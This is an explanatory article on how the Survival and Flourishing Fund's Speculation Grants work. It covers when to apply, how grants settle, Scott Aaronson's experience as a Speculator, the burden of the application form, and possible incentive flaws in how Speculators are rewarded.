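SFF says applicants generally have the best chance of approval when it has announced an active round, because Speculators notice a new application more easily than one left over from an earlier round. The settlement rules suggest another reason, which SFF doesn't state. A grant made between rounds ties up a Speculator's budget for longer.

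Assume that SFF settles the grants on September 30 each year. Alice's $50,000 would then be unavailable for these periods:

| Date of Alice's approval | Round that settles it | Time until settlement |
|---|---|---|
| May 1, 2026 | 2026 | 5 months |
| May 20, 2026 | 2027 | 16 months |
| December 21, 2026 | 2027 | 9 months |
| May 1, 2027 | 2027 | 5 months |

Alice gets no extra budget for the longer wait. If the grant has the same value and the multiplier is 3, she gets $99,000 back in each case. But if she approves Alder's request in December, she has $50,000 less for the organizations that apply in April, and she has to decide before seeing them. This doesn't matter if she always has budget left over. If she usually spends it all, Alder has to look better than an organization she hasn't heard of yet.

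Speculators approve a lot of money around the deadline. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a Recommender from the 2026 round criticized the fund. SFC, which runs SFF's operations, replied in the comments that Speculators approved over $8 million in April and May 2026, more than all the Speculation Grants in the 2025 results table combined. The total is consistent with Speculators saving budget for the deadline, but most applications probably arrive then too, so it doesn't prove that a December applicant has worse odds.

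Alder's best argument in December is probably urgency. If it needs money to keep a researcher whose contract ends in March, waiting until April to compare it with other applicants would be too late. If it has no urgent need, a Speculator loses little by waiting. The question about why the applicant needs money quickly is optional, but an applicant between rounds has good reason to answer it.

### One Speculator's account

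In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, an early Speculator, gave readers of his blog one week to suggest charities for his $200,000. He would commit money to the ones he liked if they then filed SFF's formal application and no other Speculator funded them first.

Aaronson received more than twenty pitches. Two weeks after the invitation, he divided the whole budget among nine education programs, most of them in mathematics and science (Aaronson, 2022, *Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant WINNERS!*). The largest grant was $57,000 for Canada/USA Mathcamp, which he had attended as a teenager.

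The application form influenced his choice. In January he told readers that it "isn't too bad", but by February he called it "somewhat time-consuming". He doubted that a larger global health charity would bother with it for $20,000, but thought a small math program that might close without the money would.

Aaronson also wrote that climate change and pandemic preparedness were higher priorities than math camps, but that he knew much more about education. SFF lets Speculators make such choices, even when the next round is unlikely to value what they fund, but they risk ending up with a smaller budget.

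Applicants can still approach some Speculators directly, since six of the eighteen on SFF's public list give an email address. But emailing a Speculator doesn't replace submitting the form, and SFF won't review proposals it receives by email.

### What the applicant has to weigh

Applicants who want money sooner must submit the full application. SFF says they have to provide "more information, not less", because the same application will be evaluated later in the round.

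People disagree about how much of a burden this is. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by a Recommender, calls the form "exceptionally long and annoying" and says it puts off promising projects. A commenter used to applying to the US National Institutes of Health, where applications can exceed 100 pages, found SFF's form much easier, although it had many near-duplicate questions. SFC replied that a shorter form would attract more low-effort applications, which would compete for the evaluators' attention. It also said it was working on improvements for applicants.

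In return for the work, a successful applicant gets a minimum level of total funding, but its reputation may suffer if Recommenders think poorly of the grant. If they think well of it, the organization's reputation improves and the Speculator's budget grows.

An organization that Recommenders rejected completely doesn't appear in SFF's results tables, so the public part of the risk is smaller than it sounds. The Recommenders will still know about the rejection, and some of them may be Speculators or return in a later round.

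An organization that was unsuccessful in 2026 can reapply. SFF suggests doing so after it has announced the current round's recommendations, because a new application is more visible to Speculators than an old one. The next round will also have different Recommenders. Organizations that SFF has already funded need a new application too.

December is an awkward time to apply, though, because it falls after the planned announcement dates for all the 2026 rounds but probably before the 2027 round opens, when chances should be better. SFF accepts new applications at any time but generally allows only one per round, and Alder's December application would already count as its entry for 2027. If Alder wanted to make changes in April, using the edit link would be safer than applying again, though SFF doesn't say whether an edit brings an application back to the Speculators' attention.

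According to the same critical post, SFF had recently tried eligibility policies meant to stop advocacy projects from taking a large share of the money. The rules for 2027 may therefore differ from those of earlier rounds, so advocacy groups also have reason to check them.

An SFF application may also reach other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2025) arranged to share applications with the Effective Institutions Project, which expected to recommend $5–15 million to SFF applicants that year. The project could also review applications that arrived after the 2025 deadline, but it isn't clear whether the arrangement still applies to new applications.

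A separate application to Lightcone Commons, a newer platform that also distributes money through the S-Process, would take less work because the form has only four required sections. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* also invites individuals to apply and offers fiscal sponsorship to those whose work qualifies as charitable, whereas SFF expects individuals to find a sponsor first.

### Could Speculators gain from dangerous bets?

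When SFF advertised the program to a wider audience, a commenter pointed out a possible flaw in impact futures. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of looking far more valuable than all the other Speculation Grants combined, but does more harm than good on average. If the software can't value a grant below zero, a Speculator loses no more budget for funding a harmful project than a useless one. Funding the project is even more attractive if no other Speculator will, because the reward isn't shared. SFF doesn't appear to have replied.

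Whether the bet pays off depends on how Tallinn sets the total. If he keeps the multiplier at 3, a $50,000 grant can return at most $150,000. A 10% chance of $150,000 is worth $15,000, so Alice should expect to lose most of her $50,000.

The objection is much stronger if he fixes the total in advance. Suppose he sets aside $6 million, and the other Speculators' grants would normally be worth $2 million. Alice's risky grant succeeds, and the Recommenders value each of its dollars at a hundred times the best dollar elsewhere in the round. Her dollars count as $1 each, and everyone else's grants count for only $20,000 in total. Alice's $50,000 is then 71% of the combined value, so she gets about $4.3 million in new budget. Even a 10% chance of that would be well worth $50,000 to her.

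This is an extreme case, and Tallinn could reduce the total if he anticipated it. SFF also treats Speculators' choices as suggestions, so it can refuse to make a grant, and it expects Speculators to tell one another what they have approved. But the rules don't give the other Speculators a veto. About 40 people can each approve a grant alone, so the most optimistic of them can approve a project even if the rest think it is dangerous.

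### Who controls entry

The same rule makes it easier for an unusual project to get in, since Alder needs only one Speculator who likes its plan. But so many Speculators are anonymous that applicants can't tell whether anyone in the group knows their field.

Getting into the round may be the hardest part, judging by SFC's reply to the critical post, which put the number of proposals at about 120 in 2025 and about 200 in 2026. SFF recommended money for 88 applicants in 2025, or roughly 73% of the proposals. That is well above the 56% ceiling that the "over 95%" figure implied for 2024 and 2025 together. Both can be right only if Recommenders evaluated more than 180 applications in 2024, so SFF's percentage may be less exact than it looks. With about 200 proposals, the success rate in 2026 could have been lower.

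Recommenders can bypass the Speculators by whitelisting an application, but they rarely do, and this can't help Alder before the 2027 round has Recommenders.

If Alice is also a Recommender, the software removes her estimates when it values her own grant, so she can't directly increase her own reward. SFF describes this safeguard only for settling budgets, so her estimates may still affect how much the round recommends for Beta, and she can argue for Beta in the meetings.

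Her estimates still count when the software values other Speculators' grants. If the total is fixed, she could increase her own share by scoring those grants low. But that would distort her recommendations in the round, which gives her a reason not to do it. There is no public evidence that anyone has.

SFF gives no feedback to applicants who fail to get a Speculation Grant, so they can't tell whether 40 people read the application and disliked it or nobody read it. That makes it hard to decide whether to change the project or send the same application again when a round is open.
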